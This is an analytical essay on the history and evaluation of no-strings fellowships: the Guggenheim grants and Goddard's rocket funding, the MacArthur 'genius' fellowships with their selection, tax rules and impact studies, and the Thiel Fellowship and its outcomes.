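Simon Guggenheim, a former United States senator from a mining family, and his wife set up a foundation with $3 million in 1925, in memory of their son. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Guggenheim Fellowships* (1925) reported that it offered fellowships for research in any field and for work in the arts, "under the freest possible conditions". Like Woodward, the Guggenheims wanted people who had already shown exceptional ability, but they left fellows to do their own work and did not try to absorb them into an organisation.

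The Guggenheim Foundation awarded its first fellowships to 15 people in 1925. Vassar (1925) records the news on 31 May of that year, when its history professor Violet Barbour received $2,500 to study Anglo-Dutch relations. The foundation's *A Brief History of the Fellowship Program* dates this group to 1926, but the fellows named that April were a second group of 37, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Guggenheim Foundation Awards Announced* (1926). The first group also included the composer Aaron Copland, the only one without a college degree, according to MDWiki's *List of Guggenheim Fellowships awarded in 1925*.

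*Guggenheim Foundation Announces Fellowships* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1927) gives the rules for the foundation's third general competition. Candidates applied for themselves by 15 November, whereas the MacArthur Foundation would later rely on secret nominations. The Guggenheim Foundation made its final choices in early March. It planned to keep about 50 fellows, normally aged 25 to 35, and to pay each no more than $2,500 for a year. Fellows had to work abroad, a condition the foundation dropped with the 1941 competition.

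Experts judged the Guggenheim Foundation's applicants. Under the current procedure, described in the foundation's *About The Foundation*, artists review artists and historians review historians. These advisers, all former fellows, rank the applicants in their field, and a committee of selection makes the final recommendations. A committee of that name existed by 1938, since Moe (1939), in *Fellowships in the United States of America, 1939*, listed its members. Like the courts in David's theory, the foundation relied on a person's standing among their peers, but it asked the peers directly.

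In 1938 the foundation gave $135,000 to 58 of 1,000 applicants, according to Time (1938). That is about 6% of applicants and $2,300 each. Several of the winners had no university post. One was a freelance writer who wanted to study radical political movements, and another, from the government's Federal Writers' Project, planned to collect the tall tales of Portuguese fishermen in New England. A year's living costs gave people like these time to work on their projects, which the Carnegie minor grants had rarely offered.

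The Guggenheim Foundation measures its success by what its fellows became. *Announcing the 2025 Guggenheim Fellows* (2025) counts more than 125 Nobel laureates among over 19,000 fellows. It also cites books such as *Their Eyes Were Watching God*, which Zora Neale Hurston wrote in 1936 on a fellowship and, according to the foundation, dedicated to its first president. The prize count could reflect whom the foundation selected rather than what its grants did, as it could for MacArthur's fellows. Hurston's book is better evidence of the grant's effect, because the fellowship covered the time in which she wrote it, though she might have written it later without the money.

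The Guggenheim Foundation avoided Woodward's problem of accountability largely by asking less of its fellows. Each fellow received a fixed sum for a fixed period, and the foundation did not need to own the results. A funder that supported Burbank on those terms would have had much less to quarrel with him about, but it would have learned no more about his methods than the Carnegie Institution did.

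### Robert Goddard

Robert Goddard, a physicist at Clark University in Massachusetts, needed far more than $2,500 a year to build rockets. In 1926 he launched the first one to run on liquid fuel. By 1927 he had received $10,000 from the Smithsonian Institution, according to NASA Earth Observatory, and EncycloSearch also lists him as a Carnegie Institution grantee. He paid for many experiments himself. The *New York Times* had mocked him in 1920 for supposedly not knowing high-school physics, and when he tried to recruit engineers from universities, none would join him, according to Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors.

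In 1929 Goddard met the aviator Charles Lindbergh, who took up his cause with his friend Harry Guggenheim. Harry's father, Daniel, paid for the work. Daniel was Simon Guggenheim's brother, but he and his family funded Goddard separately from the fellowships, so no jury was involved.

Accounts of the Guggenheims' grants to Goddard differ. Smithsonian Magazine's *Reaching Toward Space* gives a first grant of $50,000 and a total of $188,500, while Philanthropy Roundtable gives a first grant of $100,000. The Sands Point Preserve Conservancy, which looks after a former Guggenheim estate, puts the total at $183,500. The Air Force Historical Foundation (2022) dates the $50,000 to November 1929, but *The Papers of Robert H. Goddard* (Goddard and Pendray, 1970), the edition of his diaries and letters, records a first grant in 1930 that covered two years. The figures for the first grant would be consistent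 if Daniel Guggenheim promised $100,000 over a longer period in 1929 and paid half before the work paused in 1932. Either total would have paid for about 80 fellowships in 1938.

Goddard moved to Roswell, New Mexico, where he could work on rockets full-time. On 30 December 1930 an 11-foot rocket reached 2,000 feet and 500 miles per hour, according to Clark University's *The Goddard Rocket Researches*. Over the next decade he worked on gyroscopic control, steering vanes in the exhaust, swivelling engines and powered fuel pumps, all of which later rocket builders used. He published a progress report through the Smithsonian in 1936.

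Goddard's patrons judged him mostly on trust. On 23 September 1935 Lindbergh and Harry Guggenheim came to Roswell to watch a launch, but a technical fault kept the rocket on the ground. They stayed confident because earlier rockets of the same type had flown. None of the Guggenheims who paid for the work ever saw one fly. According to Clark University's summary of his Goddard biography, the historian David Clary concludes that the yearly funding between 1934 and 1942 owed far more to Lindbergh's influence than to Goddard's achievements.

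Clary criticises how the Guggenheims chose, but this doesn't show that they chose badly. Few scientists took an interest in rockets in 1929, so an expert jury might well have turned Goddard down, and Woodward's preference for research that society approved of would have ruled him out too. Lindbergh could back Goddard because he didn't need anyone else's agreement. That freedom also meant that nobody with the right knowledge regularly checked the work or asked whether Goddard should hire more engineers.

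The Guggenheim family also did not require Goddard to share what he learned. He chose Roswell partly to keep other rocket builders from using his ideas before he had finished with them, much as Galileo had kept his best telescopes from other astronomers. According to NASA Earth Observatory, his work was "virtually ignored in the United States" and made little impression on the government. The grants allowed Goddard to do much more than he could have on a professor's salary, but his secrecy limited how much others gained from it.

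## The MacArthur fellowships, 1981–2026

The Guggenheim Foundation asked little of its fellows, but they had to apply and describe the work they wanted to do. The MacArthur Foundation required neither. Its money came from John D. MacArthur, the sole owner of the insurance company Bankers Life and Casualty and one of the three richest men in America when he died in 1978.

### Where the idea came from

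In December 1976 the *American Heart Journal* published "Of Venture Research", an essay by the doctor George Burch. He argued that funders should set money aside so that truly creative people could be alone and think, without grant applications, review committees or pressure to publish. William Kirby, a director of the new foundation, brought the essay to one of the board's first meetings, in August 1978. J. Roderick MacArthur, the founder's son and a fellow director, then proposed the fellowships. The directors sought reactions to the idea from scientists, humanists and other foundations at meetings in Chicago, New York and elsewhere.

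Burch had been writing about scientific investigators, but the directors extended his idea to every profession. They wanted to pay creative people enough to live decently without other work, for long enough that the recipients could set their own agenda, and otherwise leave them alone.

The board agreed much less about the rest of the foundation. According to *John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation*, a profile by InfluenceWatch, a website critical of left-leaning philanthropy, Roderick MacArthur and another director fought openly, and members took control of separate areas of grantmaking. Critics on both left and right ridiculed the first fellowships in 1981. Such a divided board may have found it convenient to let outsiders choose the fellows. The foundation instead says that the programme's credibility depends on showing that experts chose people on merit.

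### The tax rule on foundation grants to individuals

American tax law complicates private foundations' grants to individuals. A foundation owes an excise tax on a grant to an individual for travel, study or similar purposes unless the grant meets several conditions, which the IRS explains in *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*. The IRS must approve the foundation's selection procedure in advance, and the foundation must choose grantees on an "objective and nondiscriminatory" basis. This ordinarily means choosing from a broad group, using criteria that fit the purpose of the grant, with selectors who cannot gain from the choice. In one of the agency's examples, a company foundation meets this standard by letting three outside educators choose 100 scholars a year from about 2,000 employees' children. A trust failed to meet it because it favoured its founder's relatives.

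According to the IRS, the grant must also fit one of three descriptions. It can pay for study at an educational institution, be a prize for someone selected from the general public, or serve a specific purpose such as producing a report or improving a skill. To get approval, the foundation must plan to collect reports that show whether grantees did what the money was for.

Foundations can make no-strings awards for past achievement without meeting the reporting condition. In a 1977 ruling on foundation awards for excellence in journalism, the IRS found that an award the winner could spend freely was not a grant for travel or study, so the conditions did not apply. The conditions did apply if the winner had to spend the award on a three-month trip around the United States to learn about the federal government. A regulation reproduced by FindLaw sets a related test for tax-free prizes, under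 which the winner must have taken no action to enter and must owe no substantial future services.

The MacArthur fellowship fits these rules well, since fellows do not apply and owe nothing in return. It fits the rule on past achievement less well, because the foundation says the fellowship is not a lifetime achievement award and chooses people partly for what they may do next. The IRS does not discuss the programme in its rulings, so this is an inference from the fellowship's design, not the foundation's own legal reasoning.

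The rule makes it easier for a private foundation to give unrestricted money to people with past achievements than to fund an unknown person's future work. To back unknown people, a foundation can set up an approved procedure and ask for reports. It can also fund another organisation that chooses the recipients, provided the foundation does not earmark money for anyone by name and has no power over the selection. Donors who rely on this exception for regranting must therefore leave the choice to the regrantor.

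### How a nominee becomes a fellow

The foundation invites nominators from many fields. It finds them through its directors, past nominators and other experts. They serve confidentially and without pay for several months, and then the foundation replaces them. Each nominator writes a statement about the quality of the nominee's work and what the award would do for the nominee, and suggests people who could give an independent opinion.

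About 2,000 nominations arrive each year. A staff member checks whether each one is plausible and timely, and researches the stronger candidates. The selection committee receives a file with letters from outside experts and samples of the nominee's work, such as articles, films or recordings. The committee, which has about 12 members and is also anonymous, can ask for further investigation, postpone a decision until the nominee has finished more work, or drop the nomination. At the end of the cycle it recommends a group to the board of directors, which makes the final decision.

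In a usual year, the foundation chooses 22 to 25 fellows from 2,000 nominations, or about one for every 80 to 90. The average nominee's chance is somewhat higher if some people are nominated more than once. For example, if a quarter of the nominations were repeats, 22 fellows would come from 1,500 people, or about one in 70.

Selecting fellows this way takes a great deal of work. If a nomination takes two hours to write, 2,000 of them take 4,000 hours, or about 180 hours for each of 22 fellows, before staff and outside experts have done anything. The foundation can justify that for awards of $800,000 each, or $17.6 million for the class, but a fund making $20,000 grants could not. The process would also be too slow for anyone who needed an answer within a month.

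The foundation's selection process is hard to lobby. Candidates cannot apply and usually do not know that anyone has nominated them. The nominators change constantly, and a candidate whose friend becomes one must still get past the staff, the outside experts, the committee and the board. The secrecy is imperfect, however. *MacArthur Awards*, an essay in the Los Angeles Times, said that academics gossip and that one hears about committee meetings in detail. It also repeated critics' complaints that the awards leaned to the left and favoured the East Coast. More recently, *A Word About Those Genius Grants and "Lotto Philanthropy"* counted nine people with Ivy League connections among 21 new fellows, although it supported the programme.

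The MacArthur Foundation's *Five Myths About the MacArthur Genius Grants* responds to the charge of secrecy by pointing out that the foundation publishes its selection procedure on its website. That answers only part of the complaint, because the published procedure does not identify the people who carried it out. An outsider cannot tell whether the nominators for a given year knew mostly people like themselves.

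Nominees who are not chosen can stay in the pool for years. This lets the committee wait for a book or an experiment instead of guessing how it will turn out, and lets one year's committee correct another's mistake without a new nomination. Staying in the pool longer doesn't raise the average nominee's chance of a fellowship, because the number of places stays the same. If the foundation kept every nominee in contention for three years, about 6,000 candidates would be competing for 22 places.

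The committee learns more about a candidate each year it waits, but the candidate may also need the award less. A novelist whose third book wins a major prize is a safer choice than she was after her first, but by then she probably has a publisher and a teaching job.

### What fellows receive and how they use it

The MacArthur Foundation pays the $800,000 in 20 quarterly instalments of $40,000. Fellows must be citizens or residents of the United States and cannot hold elective office. The foundation selects them for exceptional creativity, for promise based on past accomplishments, and for the potential of the fellowship to help their later work. After the latest review, Marlies Carruth, who directs the programme, put the last criterion more strongly in *Reflections and Results from Our Fellows Strategy Review*, saying that the foundation prefers people who would benefit from the money or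 the visibility over those who are already well off or prominent.

The grants were smaller in the mid-1990s, ranging from $150,000 to $375,000 plus health insurance, according to Durso's *As MacArthur Fellowship Turns 15, Recipients Reflect On Its Impact*. Margie Profet, one of the fellows Durso interviewed, had worked on reproductive biology for ten years when she won in 1993, and used the fellowship to switch fields. Another, the historian of science Frank Sulloway, said his fellowship was the only period of his life when he wasn't living hand to mouth.

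Some of the fellowships' effects would not appear in a list of publications. The novelist Sandra Cisneros, who won $255,000 in 1995, said in Chicago magazine's *MacArthur Fellows* that the award let her spend more time with her dying father while she was writing *Caramelo*. She also paid for gatherings of Latino fellows. The foundation has heard of other fellows using the money for childcare, retirement savings or the salaries of a dance company.

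The committee has sometimes chosen people whom an ordinary prize jury would probably have missed. *Creative Space* (Orr, 2004) describes one fellow, Tommie Lindsey, a public school teacher who had coached speech and debate for 15 years. *Taking a Measure of MacArthur Prize*, by the journalist Ron Cowen, examined the citations of one year's 16 scientists in the 1980s. The mathematician Robert Coleman came last, with two papers cited five times in total the year before. An official told Cowen that the foundation looked for quality, not quantity. Low citation counts are common in mathematics, so Coleman's selection is only modest evidence that the committee takes risks.

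### What fellows told the foundation

The MacArthur Foundation has reviewed the programme thoroughly twice. It summarised the first review in *MacArthur Fellows Program* (August 2013), and three outside firms wrote up the second in a 2024 document with the same title. Both reviews relied mainly on asking people what they thought.

| | 2012–13 review | 2023–24 review |
|---|---|---|
| Who carried it out | Foundation's director of evaluation, Icosystem, Harris Interactive | Learning for Action, Public Profit, The Harris Poll |
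| Fellows who answered the survey | 300 of 704 (43%) | 415 (46%) |
| Peers of fellows | 105 polled online or by phone | 318 polled, 18 peers and field leaders interviewed |
| Nominators | 5 interviewed | 1,973 surveyed (29%), 12 interviewed |
| Committee members interviewed | 14 | 6 |
| Comparison group | None | None |

In the first review, 93% of the fellows who answered said the fellowship had improved their financial stability, which is unsurprising because they had received several hundred thousand dollars. Eighty-eight percent reported more opportunity to express their creativity, and 85% reported a stronger sense of independence. Fellows also said the benefits lasted well beyond the five-year fellowship. The evaluators did not try to list what fellows had accomplished, so the review cannot show whether independence led to better work.

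The second review examined changes in fellows' work. In the 2023 survey, 73% said they had continued in the same direction and 29% said they had changed direction because of the fellowship, with some choosing both answers. In both the sciences and the humanities, 41% of fellows had changed direction. Another 31% had started a new collaboration. Some fellows said the award lowered their financial risk, which let them act on ideas they already had.

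If the 29% figure is right, the fellowship changed the work of a substantial minority, while most people did more of what they were already doing. The money could still have made a difference to people who continued in the same direction. Priestley kept studying gases when Fothergill's friends funded his research, and he did more experiments as a result.

More than half of the fellows did not answer, however, so the share who changed direction is uncertain. The 46% response rate implies that the evaluators wrote to about 900 fellows, of whom about 120 reported a change of direction. The true share would be 13% if none of the nonrespondents had changed direction and about 67% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but fellows who feel grateful or successful are probably more willing to fill in the foundation's survey. The first review surveyed only 704 of the 873 people who had won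 by then, so it left out 169 fellows in addition to any who did not answer.

Both reviews endorsed the programme. The first found it "well designed and high functioning", and the second saw no need to change its core structure. Most of the evidence came from fellows, nominators, selectors and staff, who all had some attachment to the programme. Their answers can reveal faults in the process. In 2012, for example, fellows complained that the foundation no longer brought them together. But the answers are much weaker evidence that the programme achieves its aims.

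### What the recognition does

In the 2023 survey, 65% of respondents said the fellowship had brought professional opportunities they would not otherwise have had, and 37% had received funding from new sources. Another question found that 83% thought it had further validated their work within their fields. These are the strongest signs of a certification effect in the foundation's evidence.

The effect seemed larger for people whose colleagues had underrated them. Among women, 95% reported more respect from peers, compared with 89% of men, and women reported somewhat larger gains on nearly every question. One woman said she repeated to a dean something she had been saying for a long time, and the dean finally heard her. Among Asian, Black and Latino fellows, 87% to 90% said their work had become more ambitious, compared with 75% of white fellows. These three groups had only about 30 respondents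 each, so a few answers could move any of their percentages by ten points.

A plausible explanation is that an award from a famous foundation changes people's opinion of someone they had doubted more than their opinion of someone they already admired. But every fellow receives the money and the recognition together, so the survey cannot show how much each contributes. *Matthew*, a study by the economists Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, isolated the effect of recognition by counting citations to papers that scientists had published before they won appointments from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Those papers had a small, brief gain in citations, which had to come from the scientists' new status because the money could not have improved papers they had already published.

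The same attention harmed some fellows. In the first review, 8% reported a negative effect on their personal activities or time with their families. The second review described pressure to live up to the "genius" label and jealousy from colleagues, which disrupted several fellows' lives. A few had trouble raising money elsewhere after the award, and others faced accusations of betraying their community. The evaluators thought that women, especially women of colour, might suffer more from these problems. Most fellows reported little or no harm. Carruth wrote that the foundation now recognises a "duty to care" for people it has suddenly made visible.

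A funder that copied the fellowship with smaller awards might therefore bring its grantees unwelcome attention without enough money to make up for it. An unpublicized grant carries less of this risk, but it does less to help a grantee who needs other people to take them seriously.

### Did the writers peak before the award?

In January 2005 Crain's Chicago Business assessed the programme by looking at the 31 writers who had become fellows since 1981, and concluded that 88% had written their greatest works before the award. The writers also published fewer books after it. The Missouri Review (2005) repeated the example of Thomas Pynchon, who won in 1988, 15 years after *Gravity's Rainbow*. The 31 writers' average age was 48. According to Writers Write's *Do Writers Need to Suffer to be Productive?* (2005), they had already won 14 major awards and 37 minor ones.

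No whole number of writers out of 31 comes to 88%, since 27 would be 87% and 28 would be 90%. Crain's may have left out some writers who had won too recently to judge. For example, 22 out of 25 would be 88%.

Accounts also differ on how Crain's decided which work was best. ArtsJournal quoted the newspaper as using book reviews, author profiles and the opinions of literary scholars, but the novelist Laila Lalami wrote in *MacArthur* that she understood it had looked at major awards. Awards would be a poor measure because some books receive them late, and because a committee that tends to choose prizewinners will end up with writers who won their prizes before their fellowships.

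Even a perfect judgement of quality would not show what effect the fellowship had. Suppose a writer publishes ten books whose quality varies at random, and wins the fellowship after the sixth. There is a 60% chance that the best book came before the award, even if the money changed nothing. The chance is higher if an outstanding book brought the writer to the committee's attention. The count was also premature for some writers. Cormac McCarthy, a 1981 fellow, won the Pulitzer Prize for *The Road* in 2007, two years after Crain's published its figure.

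The complaint about timing is stronger, since it does not depend on ranking anyone's books. The literary blog The Mumpsimus (2005) objected that the foundation neglected its own criterion of helping later work when it chose writers with large audiences and good advances. The blogger made an exception for the novelist Octavia Butler, and suggested that fellows who did not need the money should pool some of it and give it to people who did.

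In *What Is The Macarthur Foundation Doing?*, the economist Michael Giberson offered an explanation for the lateness. He argued that the foundation's reputation depends on what fellows did before they won, because nobody blames it for what they do afterward. Choosing someone mediocre would make it look foolish, so it does best by choosing people whose work is already admired. Giberson was guessing at the foundation's motives, but his reasoning applies to any funder whose list of grantees is public.

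### Scientists' citations before and after

The data on scientists is better. In *Impact of major awards on the subsequent work of their recipients*, Nepomuceno, Bayer and Ioannidis (2023) studied 119 fellows who won between 2004 and 2013. They compared the papers the fellows published in the award year and the two years before it with those from the second to fourth years after it. They counted citations over equally long periods for both sets of papers, so that older papers had no advantage.

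The median fellow published one more paper after the award than before. Total citations fell by a median of only two, which could easily be chance. Citations per paper fell by a median of 3.3, which is unlikely to be chance. Among Nobel laureates in the same study, citations fell by a median of 80.5.

Fellows under 42 tended to gain citations and older ones to lose them, but this is weak evidence for funding people earlier. The change for the younger group was not statistically significant, and the researchers warned that it might be chance. The age groups in their methods section were also different, with the youngest ending at 35.

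The study uses each scientist as their own comparison, which controls for talent but not for timing. If the committee chooses people just after an unusually good period, their next papers will on average look worse through reversion to the mean, even if the fellowship has no effect. Similarly, young scientists whose careers were already rising would look better. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *The impact of Nobel Prizes and MacArthur Fellowships on the winners* (2025) contrasts this reversion with the possibility that fellows use their freedom to take risks and so do either much better or much worse, but the two explanations can't be told apart from a median.

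In a New York Times report, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *A nobel prize might lower a scientist’s Impact* (2023), most replies to the study concerned its measure. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman said that such simple metrics could not easily capture productivity, especially across different fields. Dashun Wang, who studies how scientists work, said that Nobel laureates who take up a new subject publish less for about three years and then recover. If fellows follow the same pattern, the study's "after" period would include the least productive years of many of the 41% of science fellows who changed direction. Andrea Ghez, an astrophysicist who won a MacArthur fellowship in 2008 and a Nobel Prize in 2020, said that citations are a poor measure of transformative work.

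The study also left out the people for whom the fellowship might have mattered most. The researchers removed 89 fellows in the arts and humanities, then excluded 29 of the remaining 149 because their work had fewer than 100 citations over their careers. Coleman might well have been excluded for the same reason had he won 20 years later. The study is reasonable evidence that the fellowship does not quickly raise the citations of established scientists, but it leaves open whether the award helps unusual people who have hardly any.

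### Could the foundation have had a control group?

In a footnote to its 2013 review, the foundation wrote that it had not attempted a stronger design because there was no suitable control or comparison group and no similar programme to measure against. But every year its staff assemble files on people whom experts consider worthy of a fellowship and who do not receive one.

Nominees who reached the final meeting but did not make the list would be a much better comparison group for the fellows than all 2,000 nominees. Staff drop many nominees early, so a gap between the fellows and everyone else would mostly reflect the committee's skill in choosing. The committee also tries to recommend a spectrum of creative activity, so a poet may lose her place because the list already has two poets. Someone who loses for that reason is an especially good comparison, since the decision had little to do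 with her talent.

The groups are small, but pooling ten years of classes would make a comparison workable. Suppose that half of the fellows produce a major work within five years, against 40% of the near misses. With 25 people in each group, the margin of error is about 27 percentage points either way, which is too wide to detect the difference. With ten years of classes, and so 250 people in each group, the margin falls to about 9 points, and the 10-point difference would be barely detectable.

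Nominees stay in the pool, so some near misses become fellows later, which complicates the comparison. Suppose 8 of 25 do. Leaving those 8 out would remove the people the committee came to rate most highly and make the fellowship look more effective than it was. Researchers should instead keep everyone in their original group and adjust for the late winners. If the award helped late winners as much as early ones, a true effect of 10 points would appear as 6.8, and researchers could calculate the true effect from that figure.

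Nominations are confidential, so the foundation cannot easily survey people who do not know they were nominated. It could still let a researcher follow their books, papers, performances and jobs in public records, under an agreement not to name them. Comparing people across fields, such as a choreographer and an astronomer, is harder. Researchers would have to compare people within a field, or ask expert judges to rate later work without telling them who had won, though famous winners would be difficult to disguise.

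Nepomuceno and colleagues recommended comparing winners with runners-up, and suggested that funders might even choose at random among similarly strong candidates. The MacArthur committee could, for example, pick 15 fellows each year and draw another 10 by lot from 30 finalists. After a decade, the foundation would have 100 fellows chosen by lot and 200 finalists who missed out only by chance. But the committee would no longer choose all the fellows, and the foundation would have to admit that it had chosen some at random.

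Any of these designs would share the usual limit of near-miss comparisons, and none would measure the programme's intended public benefits, such as inspiring others to be creative. But researchers have found comparison groups for other prestigious awards. *Resting on Their Laureates?* (Bhattacharya, Bollyky and colleagues, 2023) matched Nobel laureates in medicine with winners of the Lasker Award, and *Does the John Bates Clark Medal Boost Subsequent Productivity and Citation Success?* (Chan, Frey and colleagues, 2013) built an artificial comparison group for prizewinning economists. The foundation was right that no other programme closely resembles its own, but a control group only needs similar people, and the foundation already had the names of its unsuccessful nominees. Ten years after the footnote, its evaluators surveyed 1,973 nominators but did not follow up any of those nominees.

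## The Thiel Fellowship, 2010–2026

The MacArthur committee can keep nominees in the pool for years while they finish a book or an experiment. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, wanted to back people at an age when most people are still choosing a degree subject. His foundation pays them to leave university, or never to start, and work on a project of their own.

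Thiel first thought of founding a university, but gave up the idea because it seemed too complicated and, as his employee Michael Gibson put it, "too much like surrendering to the system" (Newsweek, 2017). He announced the fellowship at a technology conference in September 2010, while Gibson and his colleagues were still settling the details. Gibson, a philosopher who had nearly completed a doctorate, had only just started a research job at Thiel's hedge fund, according to *How a Billionaire's Fellowship Spread Skepticism About College's Value* (Young, 2023). Danielle Strachman, a former school principal, joined a week after the announcement to help run the programme.

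Thiel said he started the fellowship because college had become overpriced and student debt pushed able people into well-paid jobs they did not care about. The journalist Max Chafkin gives a less flattering reason in *The Contrarian*, his 2021 biography of Thiel. According to Philanthropy Daily's summary, Thiel wanted a new public image after some disappointing investments, and he hired a film crew to make short documentaries about the first fellows. Both motives could be real. Neither affects whether the grants worked, but a donor who is trying to prove a point about universities has a reason to publicise the successes, and much of the evidence comes from Thiel and his former staff.

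The terms have changed a good deal since the first class.

| | First class, 2011 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Age limit | Under 20 | 22, since 2015 |
| Grant over two years | $100,000 | $200,000 by 2025; $250,000 for the 2026 class |
| New fellows | 24 | Usually about 20; 12 in 2026 |
| Progress needed to apply | An idea could be enough | "Meaningful progress" towards a concrete vision |
| Reporting | Quarterly check-ins | By 2017, updates on revenue, expenses and cash |

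According to the Thiel Fellowship's *FAQ*, fellows cannot have a degree, and students must drop out to accept. The foundation takes no share in their companies. Fellows may change projects, so the award is close to a no-strings grant, although they must work full-time and keep the staff informed.

Dropping out was less risky for these students than it sounds. MIT told its two winners in 2011 that they could return after the fellowship. Daniel Friedman, who left Yale, also thought he could go back if things went badly, and told Newsweek that the real sacrifice was leaving his friends.

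### Finding and choosing fellows

In March 2011 Thiel flew the finalists to San Francisco to present their ideas to judges, many of them his friends from technology and venture capital. The winners were 22 men and two women. Newsweek reports 80 finalists and Chafkin 44, so either 30% or 55% of the finalists won.

The fellowship soon became much harder to win. Fellowship officials told Newsweek that they received 6,000 applications in 2016, about three-quarters of them from students at universities such as Yale, Harvard, MIT and Stanford. The fellowship had at most 30 places a year, so no more than one applicant in 200 could succeed, compared with about one MacArthur nominee in 80.

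Strachman described the early procedure in Launchrock's *The Thiel Fellowship*, an interview for new founders. Applicants filled in an online form and sent links to their work. Several people read each application, and if they liked it, they asked the applicant to write again a month or two later about what had happened since. Mentors then reviewed the file, and staff held a technical interview and a "community" interview by phone. The second submission was a sensible test because it showed how much a person got done without supervision, and it took little effort to run.

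The staff chose the person more than the plan. In Bizplan's interview *The Thiel Fellowship*, Strachman said the odds of an applicant ending up on a different project might be 50-50. She encouraged even 12-year-olds to apply so that the programme would know about them.

Gibson and Strachman also scouted for people at college dormitories, mathematics competitions, shared houses and programming contests, according to Astral Codex Ten's review of Gibson's memoir, *Paper Belt on Fire*. MIT banned Gibson because he came so often to persuade its students to leave. Some of this scouting was for 1517, the venture fund that he and Strachman started when they left the fellowship in 2015, and the review does not distinguish it from their scouting for the fellowship.

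In Sourcery's *How The Thiel Fellowship Created $750B+ In Value*, Strachman lists what she looked for, including ambition, courage and the ability to make progress with few resources. She distrusted applicants who relied on test scores or who could talk about theory but not apply it. The interviewers' best-known question was what important truth very few people agree with the applicant about. Strachman's list may describe good founders accurately, but she drew it up knowing which fellows had succeeded. Testing whether the traits predict success would require checking how many rejected applicants also had them.

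### The first fellows on their own

Early fellows received about $4,000 a month and almost complete freedom. They had to find their own workspace and mentors, and several in the first two classes told Newsweek about problems with depression. Eden Full Goh, who had left Princeton to develop solar panels that follow the sun, said she wasted many days on email. Nick Cammarata, who was writing an app for teachers, had expected to learn from famous founders but found no meaningful mentoring. Two other fellows, John Marbach and David Luan, went back to university.

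Chafkin's harsher account describes a programme with unqualified staff and no structure. He reports that administrators were slow to help a fellow who seemed to have mental health and drug problems, but he heard this from two other early fellows, so it is weaker evidence than the first-hand accounts in Newsweek. Philanthropy Daily objects that a selective search through the MacArthur fellows might turn up similar cases. It might, but MacArthur fellows are usually established adults with homes and colleagues, while these fellows were teenagers who had just left theirs.

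Thiel admitted that underestimating the need for a community was "our biggest mistake the first year". The programme began helping fellows find shared housing, held more seminars and dinners, and brought in a psychologist. Jack Abraham, who took over as executive director, added mentoring on fundraising and hiring. Dylan Field, a fellow from the second class who founded the design software company Figma, said being around other fellows mattered as much to him as the money.

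### From asteroids to software

About half of the winning pitches in 2011 were for ambitious science or engineering projects. John Burnham wanted to mine passing asteroids, and Laura Deming, who had entered MIT at 14, wanted to cure age-related disease. By 2017 Newsweek found few such projects among the new fellows, and each class looked more like the rest of Silicon Valley.

Thiel's explanation was that someone with a computer can write software alone and easily raise money for it, but starting a scientific project independently is harder. The judges therefore began asking whether an idea was feasible and had a clear path to market, as well as whether it was inspiring. In the Wall Street Journal's February 2024 review of the programme, which Slashdot's *What Happened After Peter Thiel Paid 271 Students to Drop Out* quotes at length, Thiel conceded that his staff should perhaps have questioned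 the asteroid plan early on.

Some fellows still worked on social or scientific projects. Full Goh turned her solar invention into a non-profit and raised $500,000 in grants. Boyan Slat, a 2016 fellow, runs The Ocean Cleanup, a non-profit that develops ways to remove plastic from the sea. In the 2026 class, Claire Wang is building computer simulations of whole nervous systems, starting with a tiny worm's. Her classmates' ventures are more commercial and include an AI recruiter and a food delivery service in Nigeria.

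### Summers and Wadhwa

In 2013 Larry Summers, the former president of Harvard, called the fellowship "the single most misdirected bit of philanthropy in this decade". He agreed that higher education needed to change, but thought it dangerous to use charitable money to tempt people out of college. Thiel replied that elite universities were selling a false promise, since their value came from keeping most people out. He later said he wanted people to have a wider choice of paths, not for everybody to become an entrepreneur.

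Neither man's argument depends much on how well the fellows did. Summers's worry applies most to students who would never win a fellowship but might copy those who did, so counting successful fellows cannot settle it. Astral Codex Ten, though sympathetic to Gibson, notes that Thiel rejects nearly all applicants, so even Thiel does not think the average student should drop out to start a company. Without a fellowship as proof of ability, a dropout who is as able as the fellows looks to employers like anyone else who failed to finish.

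In September 2013, Vivek Wadhwa, an academic and columnist, published *Billionaire's Failed Education Experiment Proves There's No Shortcut To Success*. He argued that the fellowship had produced no notable successes, and that its modest successes came from fellows working with experienced people. Friedman, by then a mentor to other fellows, answered the critics the next month by arguing that a liberal arts education was losing its relevance.

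Little more than two years after the first class began, it was much too early for a verdict. Field's company, for example, did not release its product to the public until 2016. Wadhwa's point about experienced partners has held up better. Paul Gu left Yale in 2011 to build a local shopping website, dropped the idea, and founded the lending company Upstart with two Google executives. Gibson himself told the Wall Street Journal that building an organisation is "a team sport".

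### Eleven founders among 271 fellows

The usual measure of the fellowship's success is the number of fellows who founded a "unicorn", a start-up worth at least $1 billion. Brown (2023) counted 11 such founders among 271 fellows in *Thiel's unicorn success is awkward for colleges*, a Bloomberg opinion column written with Richard Dewey. The Washington Post also ran the column, and people often cite the figure as the newspaper's own count. The Sun Journal's reprint discloses that Brown invests in cryptocurrency, which matters because some of the largest successes on the list are cryptocurrencies.

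Eleven out of 271 is 4.1%, but luck strongly affects a count this small. Suppose every fellow had the same chance of founding such a company. If that chance were 2%, a group of 271 would include about five founders on average, and 11 or more only about 2% of the time. If it were 7%, the group would include about 19 on average, and 11 or fewer about 3% of the time. The count is therefore consistent with a true chance anywhere from roughly 2% to 7%.

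That range alone does not show the effect of the grant, which depends on what share of fellows would have founded billion-dollar companies anyway. Nobody knows that share, but the effect is easy to calculate for any assumed value. At $100,000 each, the 271 grants cost about $27 million.

| Assumed rate without the grant | Founders expected without it | Founders the grant caused | Treatment effect | Grant money per extra founder |
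|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 | 8.3 | 3.1 percentage points | $3.3 million |
| 4% | 10.8 | 0.2 | Less than 0.1 points | About $170 million |

If the rate was 1%, the fellowship was very cost-effective, and if it was 4%, the fellowship had almost no effect on this outcome. Luck adds further uncertainty, so the effect could be anywhere from 1 to 6 points at a rate of 1%, and from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 3 at a rate of 4%. A loss would mean that the fellowship had kept some founders from reaching this outcome.

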